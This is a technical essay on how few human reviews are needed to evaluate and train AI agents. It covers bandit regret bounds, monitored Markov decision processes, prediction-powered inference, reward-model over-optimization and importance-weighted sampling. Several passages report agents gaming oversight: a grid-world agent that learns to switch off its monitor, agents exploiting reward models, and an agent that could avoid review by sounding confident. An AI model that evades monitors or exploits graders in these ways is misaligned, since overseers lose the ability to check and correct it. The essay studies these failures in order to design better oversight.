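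The upper bound holds even if an adversary picks the tasks after watching the learner's earlier choices. This requires the coin to be random, because an adversary who knew which rounds the learner would see could make a bad policy look good in exactly those rounds. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also describe a "lazy" version of the learner that keeps the same policy until the next evaluation arrives. It has the same bound as long as the tasks don't depend on the learner's earlier choices. Under that condition, a company could run one version of its agent between reviews without weakening the guarantee.

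Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz show that the regret per round still vanishes in the long run even if the fraction of rounds evaluated falls towards zero, provided it is of order $(\ln T)(\ln\ln T)^2/T$ after $T$ rounds. Ignoring constants, that is about 95 evaluations in a million episodes. With 100 policies, the regret would still be of order 0.2 per episode, which no customer would accept, so the result is of little practical help.

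### When an evaluation covers only the chosen policy

So far, we have assumed that one evaluation reveals how all 100 policies would have done on the task. This is realistic when the overseer supplies a correct answer, because the developers can score every policy's answer against it. But when an engineer reviews an hour of coding, the review covers only the code that one policy wrote, and nobody knows what the other 99 would have written.

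Theorists call this a bandit problem, after a gambler who sees only the payout of the slot machine he played. When evaluations are also limited, it is a label-efficient bandit problem. The loss estimate then needs two weights, one for the chance that the learner chose the policy and one for the chance that the overseer evaluated the result. Audibert and Bubeck prove that with $K$ policies and $m$ evaluations over $T$ episodes, the best achievable regret is of order $T\sqrt{K/m}$. Here $K$ replaces the $\log K$ that appears when each evaluation reveals every policy's loss.

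| | Every episode evaluated | 10,000 of 1,000,000 evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation reveals every policy's reward | $\sqrt{T\ln K}$, about 2,100 | $T\sqrt{\ln K/m}$, about 21,000 |
| Evaluation reveals only the chosen policy's reward | $\sqrt{TK}$ = 10,000 | $T\sqrt{K/m}$ = 100,000 |

Sparse evaluation still multiplies the regret by ten, but the regret is now larger to begin with. The result, again leaving out constants, is a regret of 100,000, or a tenth of all the work. Audibert and Bubeck's guarantee for exponential weights is about 384,000 here, which is too weak to be reassuring.

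The company could get the fuller information by running all 100 policies on the same task and reviewing every result, but 10,000 reviews would then cover only 100 tasks, and the regret would be of order 210,000, about twice as high as before. Comparing four policies instead of 100 works better. It reduces the label-efficient bandit regret from 100,000 to 20,000, provided that one of the four is about as good as the best of the hundred.

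### Easier problems need fewer evaluations

The worst case requires policies that are almost equally good. If the best policy leads by a margin $\Delta$, roughly $\ln K/\Delta^2$ evaluations of all the policies are enough to find it. For 100 policies and a lead of five percentage points, that is about 1,800 evaluations, which would take the company 180,000 episodes to collect at a 1% rate. If one policy never fails, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give a bound of order $T\ln(KT)/m$, or about 1,800 mistakes in the worked example instead of 21,000. *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (2019) gives lower bounds that shrink when the losses vary less, much as the standard error of the mean rating shrinks when the ratings vary less.

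These results keep the coin's bias fixed. Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, let it change with the disagreement among the policies. In their setting, each policy predicts yes or no, and an evaluation reveals the right answer. Let $x$ be the weighted share of policies that predict yes. The learner asks for the answer with probability

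$$\min\{4x(1-x)+\eta/3,\;1\}.$$

If the policies split evenly, the learner always requests an evaluation. If 90% of the weight is on one side, it requests one about 36% of the time, and at 99%, about 4%. The learner divides each observed loss by the sampling probability for that round. It keeps the same worst-case regret bound as a learner that sees every evaluation. The expression above is a simple upper limit on the smallest sampling probability that preserves this bound.

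The saving depends on the problem. If one policy is better than every other by at least $\Delta$ in each round, the expected number of evaluations is roughly $\sqrt T/\Delta^2$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Over a million rounds, that is 4,000 for a lead of 50 percentage points and 100,000 for a lead of 10. The constants in the theorem are large, though, and for a 10-point lead its bound exceeds ten million evaluations, more than there are rounds. But in simulations with 225 policies and 50,000 rounds, Castro and colleagues found regret only slightly above that of a forecaster that sees every evaluation, while using far fewer evaluations. In the worst case, the method needs evaluations in a constant fraction of the rounds, so a company that adopts it can't know in advance how much it will spend on reviewing. Castro and colleagues leave open the bandit version, which matters most for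 reviewing an agent's work.

An overseer can reduce regret more by stepping in before the agent acts. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) studies a learner that can ask which policy will do best in a given round before choosing one. It proves a regret of order $T^2\ln K/m^2$ for $m$ queries when this is smaller than the usual bound. In a million rounds, 10,000 queries are too few to meet that condition, but with 100,000 the regret is about 460, against 6,800 for evaluations after the fact. This suits an overseer who can recognise the best plan before anyone carries it out, but the agent has to wait for the answer.

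### Learning the reward separately from the environment

An agent that works in many steps has to learn how its actions change its surroundings and which results the overseer likes. It can learn the first from unevaluated episodes. Kong and Yang (2023) build an algorithm on this division in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*. The agent first explores without any reward. It then picks from its records the actions on which the remaining candidate reward functions differ most, and asks a person whether each was good or bad. Finally, it fits a simple reward model to the answers and plans with it.

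Ignoring logarithms, the number of questions is of order

$$\frac{H\,d_R^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $d_R$ measures the complexity of the possible reward functions. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, $d_R$ is at most proportional to the number of features. $\Delta$ is now the amount by which the person's chance of answering correctly exceeds one half, so it is 0.3 for an expert who is right 80% of the time. The formula includes neither the complexity of the environment nor $\varepsilon$, the permitted shortfall from the best policy. The number of episodes still grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so cutting the shortfall from 10% to 1% may take a hundred times as many episodes, but the person answers about as many questions as before.

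This works because the true reward is either 0 or 1 and the expert's error rate stays below one half. A limited number of answers is then enough to identify the correct label for every recorded action with high probability, and more answers would add nothing. If the reward could take any value between 0 and 1, noisy answers would never determine it exactly, and greater precision would require more evaluations.

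In a small simulation, Kong and Yang's method needed about 70 questions to come within 0.02 of the best policy, while asking about random actions took about 200. Coming within 0.01 took about 150 questions and 2,000 steps, so even in this simple environment the agent took more than ten steps per question.

Other work studies settings where the agent's own behaviour affects which rewards it sees. A Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A monitored Markov decision process adds a monitor that shows the agent some rewards and hides others, though the hidden rewards still count towards the agent's total. The common exploration strategy of assuming that anything unknown is valuable and trying it can fail in this setting. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives the example of an agent that can collect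 a small coin or a large one but sees their value only after pressing a button. An agent following this strategy assumes both coins are equally valuable, takes the small one because it is closer, and learns nothing about its value because it hasn't pressed the button.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) proves the first finite-sample bound in this setting. The number of steps on which the agent may fall noticeably short of its target grows as $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. The paper also shows, in a simpler bandit setting, that this dependence is essentially unavoidable. The easy case is an overseer who evaluates every action with the same probability $p$. Then $\rho = p$ and the factor is $1/p$, the same as in the gradient's variance.

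In one experiment, an agent crosses a small grid. A button turns the monitor on or off, and each step with the monitor on subtracts 0.2 from the agent's total reward. Even when the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time, the agent found the right route, though much more slowly than with a reliable monitor. Knowing in advance how the monitor worked cut the number of steps by about 30%. In this grid, the best policy includes switching the monitor off, because monitoring lowers the agent's reward and no longer teaches it anything. This is harmless in a grid world, but it would be alarming in an agent with access to a company's logging system. An overseer should prevent the agent from influencing the random selection for review and make sure that being selected doesn't reduce its reward.

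Some rewards may be impossible to observe, for instance if reviewers never look at a certain kind of action, and more episodes do not help. Kazemipour and colleagues have their agent assume the worst about such actions after it has tried for long enough to observe their rewards. This is safe, but it rules out actions that may be good.

### What changes for language-model agents

The bounds for label-efficient prediction assume a fixed list of policies, such as four finished versions of an agent that developers want to compare. Developers who are training an agent have nothing close to such a list. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 11 billion. With 10,000 evaluations, the formula gives a regret bound of about 1,000 per episode, even though an episode can lose at most 1. Developers still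 train such models on far fewer ratings than parameters. They start from a model that already does many tasks fairly well, an advantage the theorems don't include.

Reinforcement-learning theory has a similar difficulty with states. Kazemipour and colleagues count how often the agent has tried each action in each state, and their bound grows with the number of states. A coding agent's state includes every file and message it has read, so states hardly ever repeat. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) extends the framework to agents that generalise from one state to similar ones, as neural networks do. Kong and Yang assume either a small number of states or an environment that is linear in known features. They also assume that the person's answers fit a known family of functions and that a person can judge one action by itself. An engineer can often tell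 whether a finished program works, but may not know whether opening a particular file at the twentieth step was a good decision.

Regret also leaves out the effects of one episode on the next. It compares the learner with the best single policy on the tasks that came up. If an agent writes messy code in January, its tasks in February are harder, but the best policy is scored on those same harder tasks. The agent can therefore have low regret while doing lasting damage. Limiting each loss to between 0 and 1 can also hide how severe a failure is, since a deleted database may count the same as a failed unit test.

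Most of the algorithms also assume that the rating arrives before the next round. If reviews take a week, an agent that does 100,000 tasks a month will do about 23,000 more before the developers can act on the first review.

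## Filling the gaps with predicted evaluations

The company in the running example reviews 1,000 tasks and learns nothing from the other 99,000. It could also have a cheap model guess the engineer's verdict on all 100,000 results. Such a model is called a predictor, and today it is often a language model with a grading prompt, also called a judge or a model grader. Its guesses cost far less than reviews, but some are wrong, and the wrong ones usually err in the same direction.

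If the company only wants to measure the agent, its random reviews can remove this bias. Training is harder, because an agent that learns from the guesses can also learn to exploit the mistakes in them.

### Why raw predictions mislead

Suppose the grader gives the right verdict on 90% of acceptable results and 90% of unacceptable ones. It passes 81,000 of the 90,000 acceptable results and 1,000 of the 10,000 unacceptable ones. The estimated acceptance rate is therefore 82%, when the true rate is 90%. As with careless engineers, grading more tasks would not correct the error.

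The error usually differs from agent to agent, so it can distort comparisons between them. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give an extreme case in which a judge marks a yes-or-no test using its own answers, and every model correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus others. The judge marks those extra correct answers wrong, so it ranks the models in exactly the reverse of the true order. In a more realistic test, they used Llama-3 70B's answers to mark MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which it scores 79%, and the ranking of the ten leading models changed a great deal. They also prove that a judge whose verdicts are right 90% of the time can be biased by up to 10 points in either direction, so without further assumptions it can reliably order two models only if they are more than 20 points apart.

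### Adding back the average error

The company already has what it needs to correct the grader, because it knows the engineers' verdicts on a random sample. Let $f_i$ be the predictor's guess for episode $i$. The difference $r_i-f_i$ between the evaluation and the guess is the residual. The corrected estimator is the average prediction over all $N$ episodes plus the average residual over the $n$ evaluated ones:

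$$\hat\mu_{\text{corr}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{evaluated}}(r_i-f_i).$$

Because the episodes are selected at random, the average residual in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the average residual over all the episodes. In the example, adding the average residual of about 0.08 to the average prediction of 0.82 gives a corrected estimate of about 0.90. A poor predictor doesn't bias this estimate, but it makes the residuals larger and more variable, which makes the estimate noisier.

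This is the baseline method from earlier with a separate guess for each episode in place of a single number $b$. Statisticians have long used similar formulas for missing data. The recent version for machine-learning models is called prediction-powered inference, and Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a factor $\lambda$ that sets how much weight the predictions get. Write $\bar r$ and $\bar f$ for the average evaluation and the average prediction over the evaluated episodes, and $\bar f_N$ for the average prediction over all of them. The scaled estimator is

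$$\hat\mu_\lambda=\bar r+\lambda\,(\bar f_N-\bar f).$$

With $\lambda=0$ this is the plain average of the reviews, and with $\lambda=1$ it is the corrected estimator above. The term in brackets averages zero for any $\lambda$, so scaling introduces no bias. If $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the predictions and $c$ their covariance with the evaluations, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\left(\frac1n-\frac1N\right)\left(\lambda^2\sigma_f^2-2\lambda c\right).$$

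This is smallest at $\lambda=c/\sigma_f^2$, the slope of the straight line that best predicts the evaluations from the guesses. Let $\rho=c/(\sigma\sigma_f)$ be the correlation between guess and evaluation. Substituting the best $\lambda$ gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu_\lambda)=\frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)}{n}+\frac{\rho^2\sigma^2}{N}.$$

The predictor can explain a share $\rho^2$ of the variation in the ratings, and the company averages that part over all 100,000 episodes. It can average the rest only over the episodes the engineers reviewed. When $p$ is small, the explained part adds little to the estimate's variance, so the number of reviews needed is multiplied by about $1-\rho^2$. In *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, Chen, Guo and Li (2026) recommend planning studies with the rule of thumb that a predictor that explains half the variance halves the number of labels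 needed.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Reviews needed to match 1,000 without a predictor | Standard error with 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.0095 |
| 0.3 | 911 | 0.0091 |
| 0.5 | 752 | 0.0082 |
| 0.7 | 513 | 0.0068 |
| 0.9 | 192 | 0.0042 |

A correlation of 0.5 saves only a quarter of the reviews. At 0.9, the company needs about a fifth as many and saves about \$81,000 of its \$100,000 reviewing budget, less the cost of running the grader. The saving is smaller when the company reviews a large fraction of episodes, since few gaps are left to fill. A correlation of 0.9 cuts the variance by 80% when the company reviews 1% of episodes, but by only 40% when it reviews half.

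The choice of $\lambda$ matters in practice. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out that the unscaled correction is less precise than the labels alone when the variance of the predictions is more than twice their covariance with the labels. The grader in the example narrowly meets this condition, with a variance of 0.148 and a covariance of 0.072, so using its unscaled predictions would make the estimate slightly worse than ignoring them. With $\lambda$ at 0.49, the same predictions reduce the number of reviews needed by 39%. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025), which uses a language model to measure the content of messages, adds a tuned version of the correction for this reason.

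Angelopoulos and colleagues estimate the best $\lambda$ from the data, and in large samples the result is essentially never worse than using the reviews alone. But with 20 reviews, the estimate of $\lambda$ is itself rough. Chen and colleagues note that when ratings and guesses are pass-or-fail, no other unbiased method using the same guesses is more precise than the scaled estimator in large samples.

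The predictor must be trained on different reviews from those used to correct it. A model fitted to this month's 1,000 reviews will predict them more accurately than the other 99,000 tasks, so its residuals will be too small and the correction will leave some of the bias in place. The company can train the predictor on earlier reviews, or it can use cross-fitting, which means splitting this month's reviews into five parts and predicting the results in each part with a model trained on the other four.

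Predictions can also help to compare two versions of an agent. If both versions do the same tasks, Chen and colleagues show that the benefit depends on the correlation between the predicted and actual differences in their scores. A grader may be mediocre at scoring either version but good at telling which did better on a given task, or the other way round. The company would therefore have to check separately how well the grader predicts these differences.

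### What a correlation of 0.9 demands

People who build model graders usually report how often the grader agrees with experts, but this figure can be a poor guide to how many reviews the grader saves. The grader in the example agrees with the engineers on 90% of tasks and saves 39% of the reviews. A grader that passes everything also agrees with them on 90% of tasks, but it saves no reviews because its guesses never vary. When 90% of the work is acceptable, a grader has to be right about 98% of the time on both good and bad results to reach a correlation of 0.9 with the engineers' verdicts.

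A grader like that is hard to find for the best agents. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a pass-or-fail judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can save more than half the labels, however many guesses the judge makes. In the running example, suppose the grader is wrong on 10,000 tasks, as often as the agent fails. It saves the most reviews if it flags all 10,000 bad results along with 10,000 good ones. Half its flags are then false, its squared correlation with the truth is 0.44, and it saves 44% of the reviews.

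In their experiments, savings of more than half were rare and appeared only when state-of-the-art models judged much weaker ones. The graders in those experiments are now old, but the theorem applies to newer ones too. A company can get around it only by making the grader more accurate than the agent, for instance by giving it test results the agent never saw. Checking finished code may also be easier than writing it.

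### Training on predicted rewards

When developers train an agent on a predictor's guesses, they call the predictor a reward model. The corrected estimator has a direct counterpart in training. With $Z_i$ again equal to 1 for evaluated episodes and 0 for the rest, the gradient estimate becomes

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[f_i-b+\frac{Z_i}{p}\,(r_i-f_i)\right]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_i).$$

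This estimate is right on average however inaccurate the reward model is, as long as the model's predictions don't depend on which episodes the overseer selects. Evaluating only 1% of episodes multiplied the variance of the gradient by about 100. With a well-scaled reward model whose predictions have a correlation of 0.9 with the overseer's ratings, the factor falls to about 20, assuming that the size of an episode's gradient is only weakly related to its rating. Even with this reduction, the developers need many reviews.

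Most work on reward models leaves the correction out. The agent trains only on the reward model's guesses, and the overseer's ratings improve the reward model. This avoids the noise from dividing by $p$, and one good rating can improve the guesses on thousands of later episodes. But the gradient is biased wherever the reward model is wrong.

In Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, Christiano suggests training an evaluator to predict people's ratings and using it to train the main system, with both learning in parallel. He calls the idea straightforward but suspects it would be hard to make work well. He also considers whether the evaluator should predict scores or judge which of several answers is best. With comparisons, raters can become stricter as the system improves without anyone readjusting the old scores.

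This approach let Christiano and colleagues use so little human feedback in their 2017 experiments on Atari games and simulated robots. A reward model learned to predict people's choices between clips, and the agent trained on the model's predictions. They also found that they had to keep collecting feedback throughout training. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

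The Pong agent is an early case of over-optimization, in which the agent's score from the reward model keeps rising but, beyond some point, the overseer likes the results less. A reward model is most reliable on the kinds of behaviour in its training data. Training the agent moves it towards whatever the model scores highly, including behaviour the model overrates because nobody has yet rated anything like it.

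### How far a few thousand expert ratings can go

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured how many expert ratings this kind of training needs on tasks with no answer key. Qwen3-8B, a small model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI safety research and wrote a plan for the best first experiment for each. Larger models stood in for the human experts, with Claude Opus 4.1 rating the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 rating the plans. They wrote a detailed critique of each piece and scored it out of 100. The reward model was a copy of the model being trained, so the two were about equally capable.

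To see what was achievable, Ye and Benton first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 ratings. The average score rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They call this rise the performance gap and report how much of it each method that uses fewer expert ratings recovers. As a lower baseline, they gave the small model the expert's grading instructions and trained each model on the small model's scores, stopping when the expert's ratings began to fall. This recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for plans.

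One set of methods changes only the reward model's prompt. The expert model reads ten graded examples and writes a rubric, a detailed marking guide for the weaker grader. Ye and Benton generate many rubrics, measure how well the scores from each agree with the expert's, and average the scores from the best three. The small model then trains for 50 steps, and the expert rates 100 new pieces. If the ratings have dropped by more than one standard deviation, the expert's latest critiques go into a new rubric. Otherwise, training continues.

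The other set is used to fine-tune the reward model, adjusting its parameters so that it reproduces the expert's critiques and scores. The expert grades a large first batch, then grades fresh work from the current model every few hundred training steps.

| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model with the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer ratings | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
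| Fine-tuning | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Rubrics need few ratings but soon stop helping. The run for stories used about 3,000 ratings, mostly to compare prompts and check for over-optimization, and nearly all the improvement came before the second rubric. For Haiku, rubrics did no better than the expert's original instructions. Showing the grader a few complete examples worked even worse. The exception was Qwen3-8B with separate examples for each story topic, which recovered about 35% with 5,000 ratings.

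Fine-tuning works much better but needs many ratings. On the story task, training the grader on a small number of ratings made it agree with the expert less than before, and it improved only with more ratings and repeated passes over them. The smallest setting that worked started with 3,000 ratings and added 1,500 in each later round. The setting that recovered the whole gap started with 20,000 and added 10,000 per round. At \$100 per review, even the first 3,000 ratings would cost \$300,000, three times what the company in the running example spends on reviews.

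The written critiques were essential. When Ye and Benton trained a reward model to predict only the score, using as much data as in the largest setting, it agreed well with the expert after each update, but the small model learned to exploit it within 200 steps. A reward model trained on the critiques alone did as well as one trained on both critiques and scores. This suits human reviewers, who often find it easier to explain what is wrong with a piece of work than to score it. A company that already pays an engineer for an hour's review should ask for the reasons as well as the verdict.

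It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to human experts. It may be easier for a small language model to imitate a larger one than to imitate an engineer. Ye and Benton tested two tasks with one or two runs per method, and results varied noticeably between runs that differed only in their random seed. The methods differed by more than that, so their ranking is probably more trustworthy than the exact multiples. Each task also produces a single text of about 1,000 words, which an expert can judge much faster than hours of an agent's work.

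### Why the evaluations must be renewed

Ratings go out of date as the agent learns, and so does a reward model trained on them. Ye and Benton tested this by retraining the original Qwen3-8B separately with each round's reward model. All the reward models agreed with the expert about equally well near the start of training, but after several hundred steps the later ones agreed better. Those from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the one from the first round, which was trained only on stories by the original model, did not.

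Fresh ratings don't always repair the reward model. With Haiku, over-optimization came more suddenly, and further rounds often did little to improve agreement with the expert. Ye and Benton also found it hard to reverse over-optimization, which is why they check so often. The developers should keep earlier versions of the agent so they can go back to one.

Fresh random evaluations can reveal over-optimization that the reward model's own scores hide, because those scores keep rising. Suppose that over a month of training, the reward model's pass rate rises from 90% to 96%. Engineers then review 100 random results from the latest version and pass only 86. The average residual is −0.10 with a standard error of about 0.03, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A gap of three points would need about 1,000 reviews to show up as clearly. The average can still miss a rare kind of failure that was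 absent from the reward model's training data.

The company can use the same reviews to reveal the problem and help fix it, if it records the grader's guess for each selected episode before training the grader on the engineer's verdict. The residuals then measure the current grader's errors on the current agent. Last month's residuals can't replace them, even for measurement, because a new version of the agent may cause the grader to make new kinds of errors.

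Ye and Benton also tracked the correlation between the grader's and the expert's scores, comparing only attempts at the same task. In a simplified model of training, a small step changes the expert's average score in proportion to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{exp}}\,A_{\text{pr}}\right],$$

where $R_{\text{exp}}$ is the expert's score and $A_{\text{pr}}$ is how far the reward model's score lies above its average for that task. If the two graders' scores are positively correlated within each task, the expert's average should rise. In practice this was too optimistic, and similar calculations often predicted an improvement while the expert's ratings were falling. Ye and Benton suggest that this is because some faults, such as incoherent or far too long texts, make quality collapse suddenly. The correlation was more useful for choosing between reward models built in the same way.

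Getting a clear figure for agreement also took about 1,000 ratings. The standard error of a correlation is approximately $(1-\rho^2)/\sqrt n$, which at a correlation of 0.3 gives 0.09 with 100 ratings and 0.03 with 1,000. The candidate prompts differed from one another by about 0.1, so 100 ratings could not have separated them. Detecting a large fall in the average rating takes far fewer ratings than detecting a fall in agreement.

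### Other savings, and whether to choose what gets rated

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a tenfold reduction in the preference data needed to train a model on more ordinary requests, such as writing, coding and summarising. The Google DeepMind team trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on choices between pairs of responses. A reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro made the choices in place of people. The team's method updates the language model and a separate reward model after every 64 choices. The offline method they compared it with collects all the choices on the original model's responses before training that model. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the team's method matched what the offline method achieved with 200,000.

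Part of the gain comes from unevaluated responses. After each batch of choices, the language model also trains on 64 new requests with 16 responses each. Only the reward model ranks these responses. Versions without a reward model were not competitive. Earlier online methods tended to collapse partway through training. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

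They expect a thousandfold saving at a million choices, but they got that figure by extending fitted curves well beyond the data. The simulator that made the choices also scored the final models, so the experiment shows how quickly a model can learn the simulator's preferences. The offline method is also a weak baseline for anyone who already collects new evaluations as their model changes, because it never collects ratings of the improved model's responses.

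The two papers report different results from choosing which outputs the expert rates. Ye and Benton tried picking the examples on which the reward model's repeated scores varied most, and the ones on which its scores differed most from the expert's. Neither method produced better prompts than random choice. Asghari and colleagues attached 100 small networks to their reward model and collected preferences on the pairs of responses for which the networks' predictions varied most. This gave a large improvement over picking pairs at random.

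The experiments differ enough that both results could be right. Ye and Benton chose five or ten examples to put in a prompt, and chance variation in the resulting prompt mattered more than which examples they chose. Asghari and colleagues chose thousands of comparisons for a model that learned from all of them. They could also avoid wasted questions, such as asking the rater to choose between "Positive" and "Positive sentiment". An engineer who reviews one finished program at a time has no such pairs to skip, so the gain for the company in the running example may be smaller.

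## Sampling some episodes more often than others

The company's grader is more accurate on some tasks than others. If a change touches one file and all the tests pass, its verdict is nearly always right. If the instructions were vague and the agent rewrote half the program, the grader may be little more accurate than a coin flip. When engineers review both kinds at the same 1% rate, they spend most of their effort confirming verdicts that were already right.

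The company can instead give each episode $i$ its own sampling probability $p_i$, based on anything it knows before the review, and weight the evaluation by $1/p_i$. The corrected estimate becomes

$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f_i+\frac{I_i}{p_i}(r_i-f_i)\right].$$

This is unbiased for any set of probabilities, as long as none of them is zero and the company fixes and records each one before it flips the coin. It can't reconstruct them reliably afterwards.

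Keeping the agent from influencing which tasks are reviewed matters even more here. If the company is less likely to review a task when the agent says it is confident, the agent can avoid scrutiny by sounding sure. The average is still unbiased, but the company will find fewer of the agent's mistakes.

### The best allocation for a fixed budget

Let $s_i$ be the expected size of the residual for episode $i$, or more exactly the square root of its expected square, given what the company knows before the review. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, study this estimator and give its variance. The only part that depends on the sampling probabilities is

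$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s_i^2}{p_i}.$$

Let $c_i$ be the cost of evaluating episode $i$ and $C$ the reviewing budget, so that $\sum_i c_ip_i=C$. Raising $p_i$ slightly reduces the sum of $s_i^2/p_i$ at a rate of $s_i^2/p_i^2$ and costs money at a rate of $c_i$. The reduction per dollar is therefore $s_i^2/(c_ip_i^2)$. In the best allocation this is the same for every episode, because otherwise the company could gain by moving money from one to another. It follows that

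$$p_i\propto\frac{s_i}{\sqrt{c_i}},\qquad\text{or exactly}\qquad p_i=C\,\frac{s_i/\sqrt{c_i}}{\sum_j s_j\sqrt{c_j}}.$$

An episode with twice the expected residual should have twice the sampling probability, and one that costs four times as much to review should have half the probability. When all reviews cost the same, this is Zrnic and Candès's rule that the sampling probability should be proportional to the expected size of the error.

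The formula can give a probability above 1. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) caps the probability at 1, so the overseer always evaluates the episodes with the largest expected errors and samples the others in proportion to $s_i$.

### Routine and doubtful tasks

Suppose the company has a better grader than before. On 95,000 routine tasks, it gives a pass-or-fail verdict that is right 99% of the time. The residual is 1 or −1 for 1% of these tasks and zero for the rest, which gives $s_i=0.1$. The grader scores each of the other 5,000 tasks 0.5 because it can't determine whether they are acceptable. Half of them are, so the residual is 0.5 for half and −0.5 for the other half, which gives $s_i=0.5$. As before, 90% of all the work is acceptable.

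With a review costing \$100 for either kind of task, the best allocation samples doubtful tasks five times as often as routine ones.

| | Uniform sampling | Best allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling probability, routine tasks | 1% | 0.83% |
| Sampling probability, doubtful tasks | 1% | 4.17% |
| Reviews of routine tasks | 950 | 792 |
| Reviews of doubtful tasks | 50 | 208 |
| Cost | \$100,000 | \$100,000 |
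| Standard error | 0.0048 | 0.0039 |

Uniform sampling would need about 1,530 reviews to match the best allocation's precision, which would cost \$53,000 more. The weights are essential, though, because about 833 of the 1,000 reviews in the right-hand column are passes, so a plain average would give an acceptance rate of 83% for the agent instead of 90%.

When reviews cost the same, the best allocation multiplies the number needed by roughly

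$$\frac{(\text{average of } s_i)^2}{\text{average of } s_i^2}.$$

In the example, the ratio is 0.0144/0.022, or 0.65. If $s_i$ is the same for every task, the ratio is 1 and uneven sampling has no benefit, however bad the grader is. If the grader were wrong on only one routine task in a thousand, the ratio would be about 0.23.

Hard tasks often take longer to review, which reduces the saving. If a doubtful task costs \$400 to review, the company should sample it only 2.5 times as often as a routine one, and the best allocation saves 17% of the budget instead of 35%.

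The company doesn't need precise values of $s_i$. If residuals on doubtful tasks are five times as large as on routine ones, but the company believes they are ten times as large, the part of the variance that depends on the sampling probabilities rises by 8%. The company can estimate $s_i$ for a few broad groups from last month's residuals. Or it can follow Zrnic and Candès and train a second model to predict the size of the grader's errors, using different data from the grader's.

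### Different stakes and different questions

Uneven sampling also helps when some episodes matter much more than others. If 100 of the company's tasks each have \$10,000 at stake and the other 99,900 have \$10 each, each group has about \$1 million at stake in total. A uniform 1% sample contains one high-stakes task on average, and often none. Each sampled task has a weight of 100, so a single high-stakes failure adds \$1 million to the estimated losses, while an ordinary failure adds \$1,000.

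If the grader is equally unsure about both kinds of task, $s_i$ is a thousand times as large for high-stakes tasks as for ordinary ones. The company should review all 100 high-stakes tasks and spend the other 900 reviews on the rest. A high-stakes failure then counts for \$10,000 and an ordinary one for about \$1,110.

The same approach works in training. The developers oversample high-stakes episodes and divide their rewards by the same factor, so the average gradient stays the same but single episodes no longer dominate the updates. Otherwise, they have to make every update tiny to limit the effect of an occasional huge reward, and the agent learns very little from ordinary work.

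To oversample high-stakes episodes, the company has to recognise the stakes before the review, which is easy for a payment system and hard for a harmless-looking script that deletes backups. Oversampling also can't create more high-stakes episodes, so if there are only 100, the agent has only those to learn from.

The best probabilities also depend on the question. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) considers comparisons between groups, such as how much more common an enlarged heart is in patients over 40 than in younger ones. Probabilities chosen to estimate each group's average separately may not be the best ones for comparing the groups. Suppose 90,000 of the company's tasks are in Python and 10,000 are in Rust, with equally large residuals. To estimate the overall average, it should review 900 Python tasks and 100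 Rust tasks. To compare the agent's performance in the two languages, it should review 500 of each. A company that expects to use the same reviews to answer many questions has a good reason to stay close to uniform sampling.

### One review with a weight of 10,000

The rule can fail badly when the company underestimates $s_i$. Suppose the grader's confidence is close to 100% on 20,000 of the routine tasks, and the company relies on that figure and samples each of them with a probability of 1 in 10,000. But the grader has passed 200 unacceptable results among them.

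There is a 98% chance that the engineers see none of the 200, and then the estimate is on average 0.2 percentage points too high. If they do see one, its residual of −1 gets a weight of 10,000, and that one review lowers the estimate for all 100,000 tasks by ten percentage points. The estimate is still unbiased only because this rare, large error offsets the frequent, small one on average. These 200 tasks contribute 1.4 points to the standard error, over three times as much as everything else combined. The company's own calculation will usually leave out this contribution, because its reviews will include none of these tasks.

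Statisticians call the general method importance sampling. Owen (2018), in a set of lecture slides titled *Monte Carlo*, says that it can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. Infinite variance arises when the weights have no upper limit. With a finite number of tasks and no zero probabilities, the variance is always finite, but it can still be too large for the estimate to be useful.

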